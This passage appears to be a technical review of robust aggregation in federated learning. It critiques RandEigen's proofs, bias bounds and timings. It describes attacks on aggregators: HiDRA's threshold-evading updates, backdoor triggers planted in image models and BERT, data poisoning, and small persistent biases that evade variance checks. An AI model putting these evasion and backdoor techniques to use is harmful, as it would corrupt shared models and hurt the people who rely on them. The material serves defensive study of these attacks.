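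In this construction, the clean vectors come from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. The corrupted vectors lie about √d from the origin, half of them along a direction b₁ and half along a perpendicular direction b₂. The variance is greatest along the line between the two corrupted groups, so the top direction is close to b₁ − b₂. To find this direction, we subtract the aggregator's output from the plain mean. The difference points roughly along b₁ + b₂, towards both corrupted groups, so the εn vectors that extend farthest that way are the corrupted ones. Any two of them that are perpendicular give the directions b₁ and b₂. Apart from running the aggregator, these steps take time of order nd, up to logarithmic factors.

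The reduction is sound, but it says something about aggregation only if the top direction of these sets is hard to find. Choudhary and colleagues put the cost at the smaller of n²d and d³, and say they know of no faster method for this class. They don't calculate the gap between the two leading eigenvalues, but it follows from the covariance matrix in their proof. Apart from sampling error, the variance is

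εd/2 along b₁ − b₂, and (1 − ε)·εd/2 along b₁ + b₂.

The second eigenvalue is 1 − ε times the first, so each step of power iteration multiplies the unwanted part of v by about 1 − ε or less. Shrinking that part a thousandfold takes 31 steps at a corruption rate ε of 20%, and about 690 steps at 1%. Reducing the error to 1/n takes about log(n)/ε steps of about nd operations each, so the total is far below n²d when n is large.

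An even simpler method works for this class. The inner product of two corrupted vectors from the same group is about d, while that of two clean vectors is about √d. The server can pick a vector at random and compute its inner product with each of the others. After about 1/ε tries, it will have picked a corrupted vector, whose large inner products identify its whole group.

So the reduction is not evidence that strong aggregation is slow. It starts from inputs whose top direction is easy to find, and filtering needs only a direction with high variance anyway. Choudhary and colleagues limit their conclusion to deterministic aggregators that work for every kind of distribution, and suggest randomised methods as a way forward. Power iteration is already randomised, since it starts from a random direction.

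### Algorithms that run in nearly linear time

Reading the input takes nd operations, so no aggregator can run faster. With power iteration, a single round takes close to nd operations, but the soft filter may need up to 2εn rounds, which is 2,000 rounds for 10,000 vectors and a corruption rate of 10%. Bringing the total time close to nd therefore also requires fewer rounds.

*High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) was the first paper to achieve this. Its algorithm starts with a guess ν for the mean and measures variance around ν instead of the weighted mean. Fixing the centre makes the search for good weights convex, so a semidefinite program can solve it. If the program finds weights with small variance around ν, their weighted mean is a good estimate of the true mean. If it doesn't, its dual solution proves that no such weights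 exist, and the algorithm uses that solution to move ν closer to the true mean. Only a few improved guesses are needed.

Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge's algorithm runs in time nd divided by a power of ε, up to logarithmic factors, and its error is optimal up to a constant. They use the special structure of their semidefinite programs, rather than a general-purpose solver, to prove that an approximate solution takes nearly linear time. Choudhary and colleagues object that the method depends on solving a semidefinite program in linear time, and that they know of no solver that can do this in high dimensions. That is a fair objection to the method's practicality, but it doesn't affect the theorem.

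The dependence on ε is a bigger problem for federated learning. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) gives the best previous running time as the smaller of nd/ε⁶ and nd². At a corruption rate of 10%, nd/ε⁶ is a million times nd, whereas computing the inner products for 100 clients takes only a hundred times nd.

Dong and colleagues remove the factor of 1/ε⁶ by scoring vectors along many directions at once. Their score for vector i is

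(yᵢ − μ)ᵀU(yᵢ − μ), where U = exp(αC)/Tr(exp(αC)).

C is the covariance matrix, and its matrix exponential has the same eigenvectors, but with eigenvalues exp(λⱼ) instead of λⱼ. When α is 0, every direction counts equally and the score is the squared distance from the mean, divided by d. As α grows, the score approaches the outlier score along the direction of highest variance alone. Values of α in between give weight to every direction with unusually high variance.

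This helps when corrupted vectors lie in several directions. The earlier example had 90 clean vectors, five corrupted vectors 20 units out along one axis, and five more 15 units out along another. The second corrupted group scored only about 5 on the top direction, less than some clean vectors. If we consider only the plane of those two axes and set α = 0.1, the first group scores about 250, the second about 63, and the average clean vector less than 2. One round can then reduce the weight of both groups.

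The resulting running time is of order nd up to logarithmic factors, whatever the corruption rate. Dong and colleagues state their result for any adversary who corrupts a fraction ε of the samples, with no condition on the directions. Choudhary and colleagues object that the analysis requires knowing how many directions the adversary has corrupted, but this looks mistaken. Dong and colleagues published code for their outlier-detection experiments, and Anderson and Phillips have since run the scoring method on data with 500 dimensions. The method has been tested much less on the updates of large networks.

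Diakonikolas and Kane describe both lines of work in their 2019 survey. They mention another fast algorithm, developed independently at the same time as Dong and colleagues', that also handles heavy-tailed data.

### RandEigen

Lee and colleagues present their aggregator, RandEigen, as the first to combine quasi-linear running time (nd up to logarithmic factors) with a bias bound that doesn't depend on the dimension. They write that, to their knowledge, every earlier strong aggregator needed time of order nd² or more. The two algorithms above had already done both six or seven years earlier. The paper cites Diakonikolas and Kane's survey, which discusses them, but cites neither directly. Choudhary, Aashish Kolluri and Prateek Saxena had discussed both algorithms a year before the RandEigen paper, which Kolluri and Saxena also worked on.

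What sets RandEigen apart is that it needs no clean variance and no threshold. It works as follows:

1. Multiply each vector by a random d × k matrix with Gaussian entries, where k = 100·ln(d). This turns a vector of 262,144 coordinates into one of about 1,250.
2. Estimate the top eigenvalue and top direction of the shortened vectors by power iteration.
3. Stop if the eigenvalue has changed by no more than one part in 100,000 since the previous round, if at most (1 − 5ε)n vectors remain, or if 2εn rounds have passed.
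4. Otherwise, remove each vector with a probability equal to its distance from the mean along the top direction, divided by the largest such distance. Then go back to step 2.

The output is the plain mean of the original, full-length versions of the vectors that remain.

### When the eigenvalue settles

The stopping rule relies on the top eigenvalue falling while harmful vectors remain and leveling off once they are gone. But the eigenvalue is unlikely to level off in a filter that deletes at least the farthest vector every round, because deleting one vector in a hundred typically changes it by around 1%, a thousand times the tolerance.

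RandEigen can therefore keep removing vectors after only clean ones remain. Suppose the first rounds on the running example remove exactly the ten corrupted vectors. The usual loop would stop there, with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0. In RandEigen, the 90 clean vectors are all equally far from the mean, so each one is certain to be removed. If the clean vectors instead follow a Gaussian along the top direction, a round removes about 30% of them.

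The second stopping condition should limit this damage, but it has no effect at high corruption rates. When ε = 0.2, as in most of the paper's results, (1 − 5ε)n is zero.

Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, later ran RandEigen with 30 clients on language models of up to 410 million parameters, to filter out clients whose training text carried a hidden statistical mark. On a model with 160 million parameters, about half of the clients it removed were clean. The reported rates imply that it removed roughly 4, 10 and 16 clients when 2, 5 and 9 carried the mark, with limits of 4, 10 and 18 rounds. We would expect these counts if the filter removed about one client per round and usually ran until it reached the limit. Losing the clean clients did little harm, though. Huang and colleagues report that the models' evaluation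 loss, a measure of prediction error, was at most 0.34% higher than with plain averaging.

The proof that the rule works has a gap at the same point. Lee and colleagues conclude that the share of outliers converges to zero, but they show only that, under certain conditions, it doesn't rise on average from one round to the next, so it could level off above zero. The eigenvalue can also stay the same even after the filter removes the outliers along one direction, because another direction may have just as much variance.

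### A bias bound that grows as corruption falls

For corruption rates up to 1/12, Lee and colleagues bound the expected bias by

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · σ,

where σ² is the top eigenvalue of the clean sample's covariance. The dimension d doesn't appear, but the bound gets worse as the adversary gets weaker. The table compares it with the overlap bound for a capped weighting that passes a threshold of 9σ², and with the order of the bound for weak aggregators at d = 262,144, the size of the image classifiers in the paper.

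| Corruption rate | RandEigen | Threshold of 9σ² | Weak aggregators, constants dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 903σ | 0.40σ | 51σ |
| 5% | 188σ | 0.94σ | 114σ |
| 1/12 | 116σ | 1.26σ | 148σ |

At a corruption rate of 5%, RandEigen's bound is lower than √(εd)·σ only above about 700,000 dimensions. Lee and colleagues call the bias near-optimal because the bound is constant for a fixed ε. One sentence in their appendix gives the bound's order as √ε, but this contradicts the formula.

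The factor 2/ε comes from removing vectors in proportion to their distance instead of its square. This rule is sure to remove at least as many corrupted vectors as clean ones only if all the clean vectors lie on the same side of the current mean. They do once the current mean is farther from the clean mean than any clean vector is. Lee and colleagues set aside a few clean outliers and show that the other clean vectors lie within 2√20·σ/ε of the clean mean, or 179σ at a corruption rate of 5%. When the current mean is within roughly that distance of the clean mean, their argument no longer guarantees progress.

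Setting aside the outliers causes another difficulty. The proof shows that at most εn clean vectors are too far out along any one direction, but then assumes they are the same vectors for every direction. The top direction changes from round to round, and different clean vectors may be too far out each time.

The actual bias is probably far smaller than the bound, because the trained models were accurate and a mean that was off by 188σ would be useless. Squaring the distances and using a threshold would restore the √ε guarantee, but the server would again need the value of σ².

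### What random projection preserves

The random matrix in step 1 comes from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. With high probability, such a matrix projects n vectors to on the order of log(n)/γ² dimensions while preserving all the distances between them to within a fraction γ. RandEigen uses γ = 0.1. But finding the top direction requires preserving the variance along every direction, which is a stronger condition.

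With 100 vectors, this makes little difference. The vectors span at most 100 dimensions, and a random projection to 1,250 dimensions typically changes lengths in that space by no more than about 28%. Variances can then be off by a factor of up to about two in either direction, which a filter can tolerate.

With far more vectors than dimensions, the projection can hide the corruption. Suppose d = 262,144 and the clean vectors have variance σ² in every direction. Their total variance is dσ², and the projection puts all of it into 1,250 dimensions, so each has a variance of about 210σ². Now let 5% of the vectors be corrupted, scattered just like the clean ones but centred 46σ away. They shift the mean by 2.3σ and add 100σ² to the variance along one direction. Before the projection, this direction has about 100 times the variance of any other. Afterwards it has about 310σ², compared with 210σ²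 for a typical direction, and the clean vectors account for two thirds of the score. Even a filter with squared distances would now remove about twice as many clean vectors as corrupted ones.

A clean and a corrupted vector are only about 0.2% farther apart than two clean ones, while the projection may distort each distance by 10%. The corrupted vectors account for most of the score only when εa² exceeds about dσ²/k, where a is their distance from the clean mean. The filter can therefore miss a bias of order √(εd/k)·σ. Since k grows only like log d, this bias can again grow almost as fast as √d.

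The paper's theorems don't rule this out. According to one of them, the projected top direction is the top direction of the projected data "on expectation". The first step of its proof equates two averages over the random matrix A, but both are zero, because replacing A with −A reverses their sign. Their equality therefore implies nothing about any particular projection. A second result bounds the probability that a vector's removal probability changes by more than 1/9. For 262,144 dimensions, this bound is 0.48 per vector, which is too weak to guarantee that even a small group of vectors all get roughly the right probabilities.

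The algorithm also runs fewer steps of power iteration than its proof requires, about 40 instead of about 80 for 1,250 dimensions. With 40 steps, the same formula guarantees only 45% of the top eigenvalue. Lee and colleagues report that the smaller number works well.

### The running times

In tests with 100 clients and about 262,000 parameters, RandEigen took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per training step. Chunked filtering and the no-regret rule, with blocks of 1,000 coordinates, took 32 to 42 seconds. When Lee and colleagues increased the block size, RandEigen went from about 15 times faster than filtering to more than 300 times faster at around 9,000 coordinates per block. They report that RandEigen needs at most 0.05 gigabytes of graphics memory.

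These tests compare RandEigen with methods that write out covariance matrices, not with the inner-product method. With n = 100 clients, the random projection takes ndk operations, or 3.3×10¹⁰, while the exact inner products of the full vectors take n²d, or 2.6×10⁹. The projection therefore takes about 12 times as many operations as the exact calculation it approximates, and it saves work only when n is larger than k.

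The limit of 2εn rounds becomes a problem when there are many clients. If each round computes a new k × k covariance matrix from the remaining vectors, the rounds can take up to 2εn²k² operations in total. At a corruption rate of 20%, this is more than the projection takes once there are more than about 500 vectors. The worst-case running time is no longer quasi-linear in n, though a random filter often finishes much sooner.

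The running times for the language model BERT are hard to explain. With 20 clients and about 134 million parameters, the input was roughly 100 times larger than in the image tests, yet RandEigen took only 1.6 to 1.8 seconds, less than for the small models. Three of the times listed for the other two aggregators on BERT also match times listed for the image dataset MNIST to the hundredth of a second. The researchers may have aggregated only part of BERT's parameters, or copied some figures from one table to the other. Either way, the speed measurements are credible only for the smaller models.

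## What the aggregators achieve in training, and where they fail

A bias bound covers a single average, but training computes hundreds or thousands of averages. An adversary who can't move any one of them far can still push in the same direction every round. Under the right conditions this does limited damage, because the honest gradients push back harder as the parameters drift farther. The error then settles at a level that depends on the bias.

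### From one average to a whole training run

Suppose a model has one parameter w and the loss is M·w²/2, so the honest gradient is M·w and the best value is 0. If the adversary shifts the average by Δ in every round, the update becomes

w ← w − η(M·w − Δ).

This stops moving at w = Δ/M, where the honest gradient and the bias cancel. Further rounds don't help.

Su and Xu prove a bound of this shape for strongly convex losses. With q malicious workers and N data points in total, the distance from the best parameters after t rounds is at most of order

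(1 − M²/(16L²))ᵗ · (starting distance) + √(q/N) + √(d/N).

Here M and L are the smallest and largest curvatures of the average loss. The first term halves about every 11 rounds if M and L are equal, but about every 1,100 rounds if L is ten times M.

The last two terms are the floor. The first, √(q/N), is the adversary's contribution, and the second is the ordinary sampling error. If each worker has n data points and a fraction ε of the workers are malicious, √(q/N) equals √(ε/n), so adding workers doesn't reduce it if the same fraction are malicious, but giving each worker more data does. With 20 malicious workers and 1,000 parameters, the sampling error is about seven times the adversary's term, constants aside. The bound holds even if the adversary takes over different workers in each round.

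Neural networks don't have convex losses. Yin and colleagues drop that assumption and treat the aggregator as a source of gradients that are always within Δ of the true gradient. With a step size of 1/L, one step lowers the loss by at least

(‖true gradient‖² − Δ²)/(2L).

The algorithm takes ordinary steps while the aggregated gradient is longer than 3Δ. The true gradient is then longer than 2Δ, so each step lowers the loss by at least 3Δ²/(2L), and only a limited number of these steps are possible. When the aggregated gradient's length falls to 3Δ, the true gradient's length is at most 4Δ.

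No algorithm can do much better. Suppose the loss is either (w − Δ)²/2 or (w + Δ)²/2. The gradients are w − Δ and w + Δ, so an adversary who can shift them by Δ can make the server receive w in both cases. Any value the server settles on is at least Δ from the minimum of one of the two losses, so the gradient of that loss there has magnitude at least Δ. Yin and colleagues prove a similar lower bound, Δ/2, for a class of losses with saddle points.

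### False minima

A small gradient doesn't guarantee a good model. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. For the loss (x² − y²)/2, the gradient is (x, −y), so descent moves away from y = 0. When |y| is at most Δ/2, the adversary can change the second component from −y to y. The server then receives the gradient of (x² + y²)/2, and descent leads it straight back to the saddle.

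Yin and colleagues' remedy is to jump to a random nearby point whenever the aggregated gradient is short, then descend for a limited number of steps. If the parameters travel far enough, the starting point was a saddle and training resumes. If several jumps from the same starting point fail to travel that far, the algorithm returns that starting point. The jumps have a radius of order Δ^(3/5), which for small Δ is wider than the trap. At the returned point, the curvature is no lower than about −Δ^(2/5) in any direction, ignoring constants and the dimension.

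Yin and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants, and the curvature bound has a factor of 1,900. The curvature can't be below −L anyway, so their bound adds information only when Δ is below about 10⁻¹², even in one dimension. It proves that escape is possible in principle but gives no useful assurance for a real network.

Both analyses also assume that each client sends one gradient. In practice, clients often make several passes over their own data before they report, so they send a change in parameters instead. Su and Xu leave open whether the extra passes help when some clients are malicious.

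### Attacks that ignore the defence

Zhu and colleagues established the chunked versions of filtering and the no-regret rule as defences for neural networks, in tests where a fifth of the clients were malicious. Choudhary and colleagues report that the two rules completely stopped the existing untargeted attacks, which try to ruin a model's overall accuracy. Lee and colleagues note that filtering only partly stopped one targeted attack.

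The attackers in those tests didn't adapt to the strong aggregators. Choudhary and colleagues later tracked one of the attacks, designed to defeat the trimmed mean, for 20 rounds. Both aggregators gave every malicious update a weight of zero in every round.

Lee and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2025 and added their own aggregator, RandEigen, which works on randomly shortened vectors and has no variance threshold. They trained image classifiers with about 262,000 parameters for 100 steps on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), which have ten classes each. They used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious in the main results, and averaged five trials. They also fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify sentences as positive or negative, but with only 20 clients and 20 steps.

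Some attacks planted backdoors, which make a model give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a trigger. In four image tests, the backdoor worked on 19.5% to 34.7% of triggered inputs with plain averaging, and on 2.8% to 14.1% with any of the three defences. On BERT, the defences cut the success rate from 100% to between 6.6% and 9.1%, and accuracy stayed around 92%.

A targeted attack on the image classifiers succeeded every time against plain averaging. RandEigen and the no-regret rule cut its success rate to 10%, while filtering cut it only to 30%. Apart from this case, the three defences performed about equally well against attacks that weren't designed to get past them.

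RandEigen also worked when the attacker poisoned the training data rather than the updates. It cut the success rates of two such attacks on a centrally trained MNIST model from 87% to 4.2% and from 93% to 3.1%, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to the clear difference between the gradients of poisoned and clean samples.

### An attack that knows the threshold

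HiDRA, an attack by Choudhary and colleagues, puts all the malicious updates at a single point, displaced from the honest mean in the direction opposite to that mean. The displacement is just small enough to keep each block's variance under its threshold, so the filters remove nothing.

Choudhary and colleagues used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and distributed the data at random so that all clients had the same mix. Each client trained for five passes over its data per round. They used their smaller classifiers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and their 1.7-million-parameter classifier for CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

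The attack on filtering cut accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7%, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. Accuracy fell by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and by 62 on CIFAR10. The no-regret rule did no better on the two datasets where it was fast enough to test. Earlier attacks lowered accuracy by less than five points under the same conditions.

HiDRA can work even when the attacker can't see every client's updates. When the attacker had to estimate the honest mean from only the clients it controlled, HiDRA still lowered accuracy under filtering by 86 points on MNIST, 65 on Fashion-MNIST and 26 on CIFAR10. The attack can also work with less than a fifth of the clients. With full knowledge, 5% malicious clients lowered accuracy by 74 points on Fashion-MNIST, though on CIFAR10 even 10% lowered it by only a little over 20.

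The attack shifts the average by about 0.058 each round for the smaller models, according to Choudhary and colleagues' formula. Because the threshold is fixed, 100 shifts in the same direction add up to 5.8.

The table shows Lee and colleagues' accuracy figures. In the attack rows, a fifth of the clients are malicious. The results for filtering and the no-regret rule again use the chunked versions.

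| Test | RandEigen | Filtering | No-regret | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, MNIST | 94.5% | 93.0% | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| No attack, Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| No attack, BERT | 92.5% | 92.9% | 93.7% | 94.5% |
| Trimmed-mean attack, MNIST | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.8% | 14.7% |
| Trimmed-mean attack, Fashion-MNIST | 77.8% | 78.0% | 78.4% | 12.3% |
| HiDRA, MNIST | 93.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
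| HiDRA, Fashion-MNIST | 76.8% | 10.1% | 10.5% | 8.8% |
| HiDRA, BERT | 92.7% | 43.7% | 47.1% | 44.8% |

Under HiDRA, the two older defences do about as badly as plain averaging, as we would expect if they keep every vector. RandEigen loses about one percentage point on MNIST and four on Fashion-MNIST.

### How far RandEigen's result carries

Lee and colleagues say RandEigen succeeds because it doesn't cut the vectors into blocks and has no sharp threshold for the attacker to aim at. Avoiding blocks helps because HiDRA's displacements are small in each block but all belong to the same clients. Over 262 blocks, they add 262 times as much variance along one direction as they add in a single block, and a filter that works on whole vectors can find that direction.

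An attacker who knew this could adapt, however. With only 100 vectors, even a threshold on whole vectors can let through most of the bias that gets past chunked filtering. RandEigen has no such threshold, but an attacker could place its vectors only slightly farther out than the honest ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their version of HiDRA overfits the older thresholds, and they test no attack designed against RandEigen's own removal rule. The 93.4% is therefore good evidence that RandEigen withstands HiDRA as published, but weak evidence that it would withstand later versions adapted to it.

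The tests also can't show the harm from removing too many honest clients. At ε = 0.2, RandEigen may run for 40 rounds with no effective limit on how many clients it removes. Suppose it removes all 20 malicious clients and half of the 80 honest ones. If every client has the same mix of data, the sampling error grows by a factor of only √2, which may hardly affect accuracy. But if the removed clients hold data that no remaining client has, the model can't learn from that data.

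Lee and colleagues report similar results up to a corruption rate of 0.33. Above that rate, either accuracy drops sharply or the attacks succeed as often as they do without a defence.

### Clients whose data differ

The variance of honest updates has two parts. One is sampling noise, which shrinks as each client uses more data. The other comes from real differences between the clients' data, and no amount of local data removes it:

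σ² = (noise of one sample)/b + (variance between clients)

Here b is the number of samples per client, and the formula refers to the direction in which the updates vary most.

An extreme case shows how much damage this can do. Suppose each honest client has images of only one digit, all ten digits are equally common, and the updates for different digits have length a and are perpendicular to each other. The mean update then has length a/√10. The variance between clients is a²/10, so the clean standard deviation σ is also a/√10. With a threshold of √20·σ² and 20% malicious clients, the adversary can shift the average by 1.06σ in a direction where the honest updates agree, such as that of the mean update. This is enough to cancel the mean update and stop the model from learning while still passing the check. In practice clients rarely differ this much, but the same arithmetic applies to smaller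 differences.

A better aggregator can't remove this floor. If 20 of 100 clients send unusual updates, the server can't tell whether they are honest clients with unusual data or malicious clients imitating them. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by defining robustness with κ, the number Chen and colleagues used to rate aggregators, so the permitted error grows as the clients disagree more.

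A server can find out which part of the variance dominates by running a few clean rounds in which every client doubles its number of samples. The top eigenvalue will halve if the variance is mostly noise and barely change if the clients really differ. In the second case, a threshold calibrated on randomly mixed data will be too low, and the check will usually keep failing without an attack, with the same clients losing weight each time.

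Touat and colleagues mention two ways to handle differences between clients' data: changing the loss function, and processing the updates before aggregation. *Bucketing* is an example of the second. The server shuffles the clients, averages their updates in small groups, and runs the aggregator on the group averages. This helps the median a lot. Suppose 60 honest clients send 0 and 40 send 1. Their mean is 0.4 but their median is 0, so the median is wrong even without an adversary. If the server first averages random pairs, about 36% of the pairs give 0, 48% give 0.5 and 16% give 1. The median is now 0.5, which reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.1.

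Pairing helps strong aggregators much less, because they already average most of the vectors. It halves the clean variance but nearly doubles the share of corrupted vectors, since one malicious client corrupts a whole pair. With 100 clients and a threshold of nine times the clean variance, pairing raises the overlap bound from 0.94σ to 0.99σ when 5% of clients are malicious, and from 2.3σ to 3.2σ when 20% are. In groups of three, 20% malicious clients would corrupt about half of the groups, which is too many for any aggregator to handle. When the effective rank is far above the number of clients, even the reduction in variance disappears, because the server has half as many vectors from which to measure the variance.

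### Rare clients

A bias bound limits how far the average moves, but it does not protect any particular client. In the genetic data, for example, the filter wrongly treated people from Turkey as noise.

A small group can still differ somewhat from the majority without being downweighted. Suppose 96 common clients have variance 1 along some direction, four rare clients lie a distance a from them, and the threshold for the overall variance is 9. The variance stays below the threshold until a reaches about 14.5, so at a distance of 10 the rare clients keep their full weight.

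An adversary can remove that room by imitating the rare clients. Suppose ten of the 96 common clients are malicious and send the same update as the rare ones, at a distance of 10. The variance rises to 12.9 and the check fails. The 14 clients sending that update have the highest outlier score, so the soft filter removes them all in one step. The average ends up about 0.4 from the honest mean. By that measure the defence succeeds, but the rare clients have lost all influence. If the adversary repeats this every round, the model never learns from their data.

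Overall accuracy can hide harm to small groups. Lee and colleagues report that RandEigen lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points when there is no attack. If a group makes up 2% of the test data, a model could fail on it completely and lose no more than two points of overall accuracy. A server can check for this by measuring accuracy separately for each group and counting how often each client loses weight. If clients are interchangeable, honest ones should lose weight about equally often. A client that the filter removes in nearly every round is either malicious or unusual, and somebody has to inspect its data, or the model's performance on that data, to find out which.

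### Attacks that stay small

A patient attacker can bias training while staying well below the threshold. Suppose ten of 100 clients behave like honest ones but add 1σ in a chosen direction. The variance in that direction rises by only 9%, far too little to fail a check. The mean shifts by 0.1σ per round, about the same as the random error of a 100-client mean in one direction. Over 100 rounds, however, the random errors partly cancel and add up to about 1σ, while the attacker's shifts add up to 10σ (both multiplied by the learning rate).

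Whether such pushes succeed depends on how strongly the honest gradients oppose them. In the one-parameter example, training stops at Δ/M, so the floor is higher where the loss is flatter. Strong convexity rules out flat directions, but a backdoor may well depend on them. Honest clients have no images with the attacker's trigger, so their gradients should do little to oppose a change that affects only such images.

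Lee and colleagues place attacks of this kind outside the scope of their defence. They also cite an attack that makes the internal representations of poisoned samples statistically indistinguishable from those of clean ones, and warn that doing the same to gradients would defeat any method that works by limiting bias. The backdoors they tested were easier to catch because the poisoned updates stood out, so the low success rates of those backdoors don't imply a low rate for one designed to make its updates resemble clean ones.

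A server that tracks clients across rounds has a better chance of detecting the attack. After 100 rounds, a constant displacement of 1σ is ten times the random error in one client's average, so it stands out if the server checks that direction. But honest clients with unusual data also deviate in the same way every round. Neither kind of deviation would be noticeable in a single round, and the variance check would keep passing.

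### Updates the server can't read

Updates can reveal the data they were computed from, so in secure aggregation, clients hide them with random masks that cancel in the sum. One client adds a random vector and another subtracts the same vector. The server learns only the total, which is enough to train the model but not to compute outlier scores.

Differential privacy adds noise so that the output reveals little about any one client. Touat and colleagues point out that if the clients add the noise themselves, it raises the variance of the honest updates and so gives attackers more room to bias the average. With 100 clients and 320,000 coordinates, noise of variance ν in each coordinate can raise the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance by about 3,300ν.

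Bucketing is a partial compromise. The clients in each group use masks that cancel within the group, and the server filters the group averages. But small groups provide little privacy. In a group of two, a malicious client that cooperates with the server can subtract its own update to reveal the other client's.

Touat and colleagues' protocol, Giskard, has no central server. It computes an approximate coordinate-wise median by repeatedly counting how many parties have a value at or below some number p. Each party answers 0 or 1, and small committees add up the answers under *secure multi-party computation*, without seeing individual answers, and add noise to the total for differential privacy. If the count shows a majority at or below p, the median must also be at or below p, and the next count uses a smaller number. Finding a value between −1 and 1 to within 0.001 takes 11 counts. A malicious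 party can lie, but the protocol rejects any answer other than 0 or 1, so each lie changes the count by at most one.

The protocol tolerates fewer than a quarter of the parties being malicious. In experiments with up to a million parties, it reduced the heaviest communication load on any one party by nearly three orders of magnitude compared with the closest alternative. The protocol suits large networks best, because the noise doesn't shrink when there are fewer parties. The noise in each count has variance K/(2ρ), where K is the number of questions and ρ is the privacy budget. If a total budget of ρ = 1 had to cover 320,000 coordinates equally, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 1,300 votes, which is negligible with a million parties but far more than the total number of votes with 100.

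The aggregator that allows this privacy is weak. The coordinate-wise median satisfies the robustness definition with a κ that doesn't depend on the dimension, but the definition measures the honest updates' total spread over all coordinates. If the updates have variance σ² in each of 320,000 directions, the total is 320,000σ². With 20% malicious clients, κ can't be smaller than 1/3, and even that value permits an error of about 330σ.

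A strong aggregator could also run on hidden updates in principle, because filtering needs only the inner products between them. For 100 clients and 320,000 coordinates, computing these takes about 1.6 billion multiplications under encryption each training round. If the server reads the inner products to compute the scores, it learns the length of every update and the angles between them, so the scores would have to stay hidden as well.
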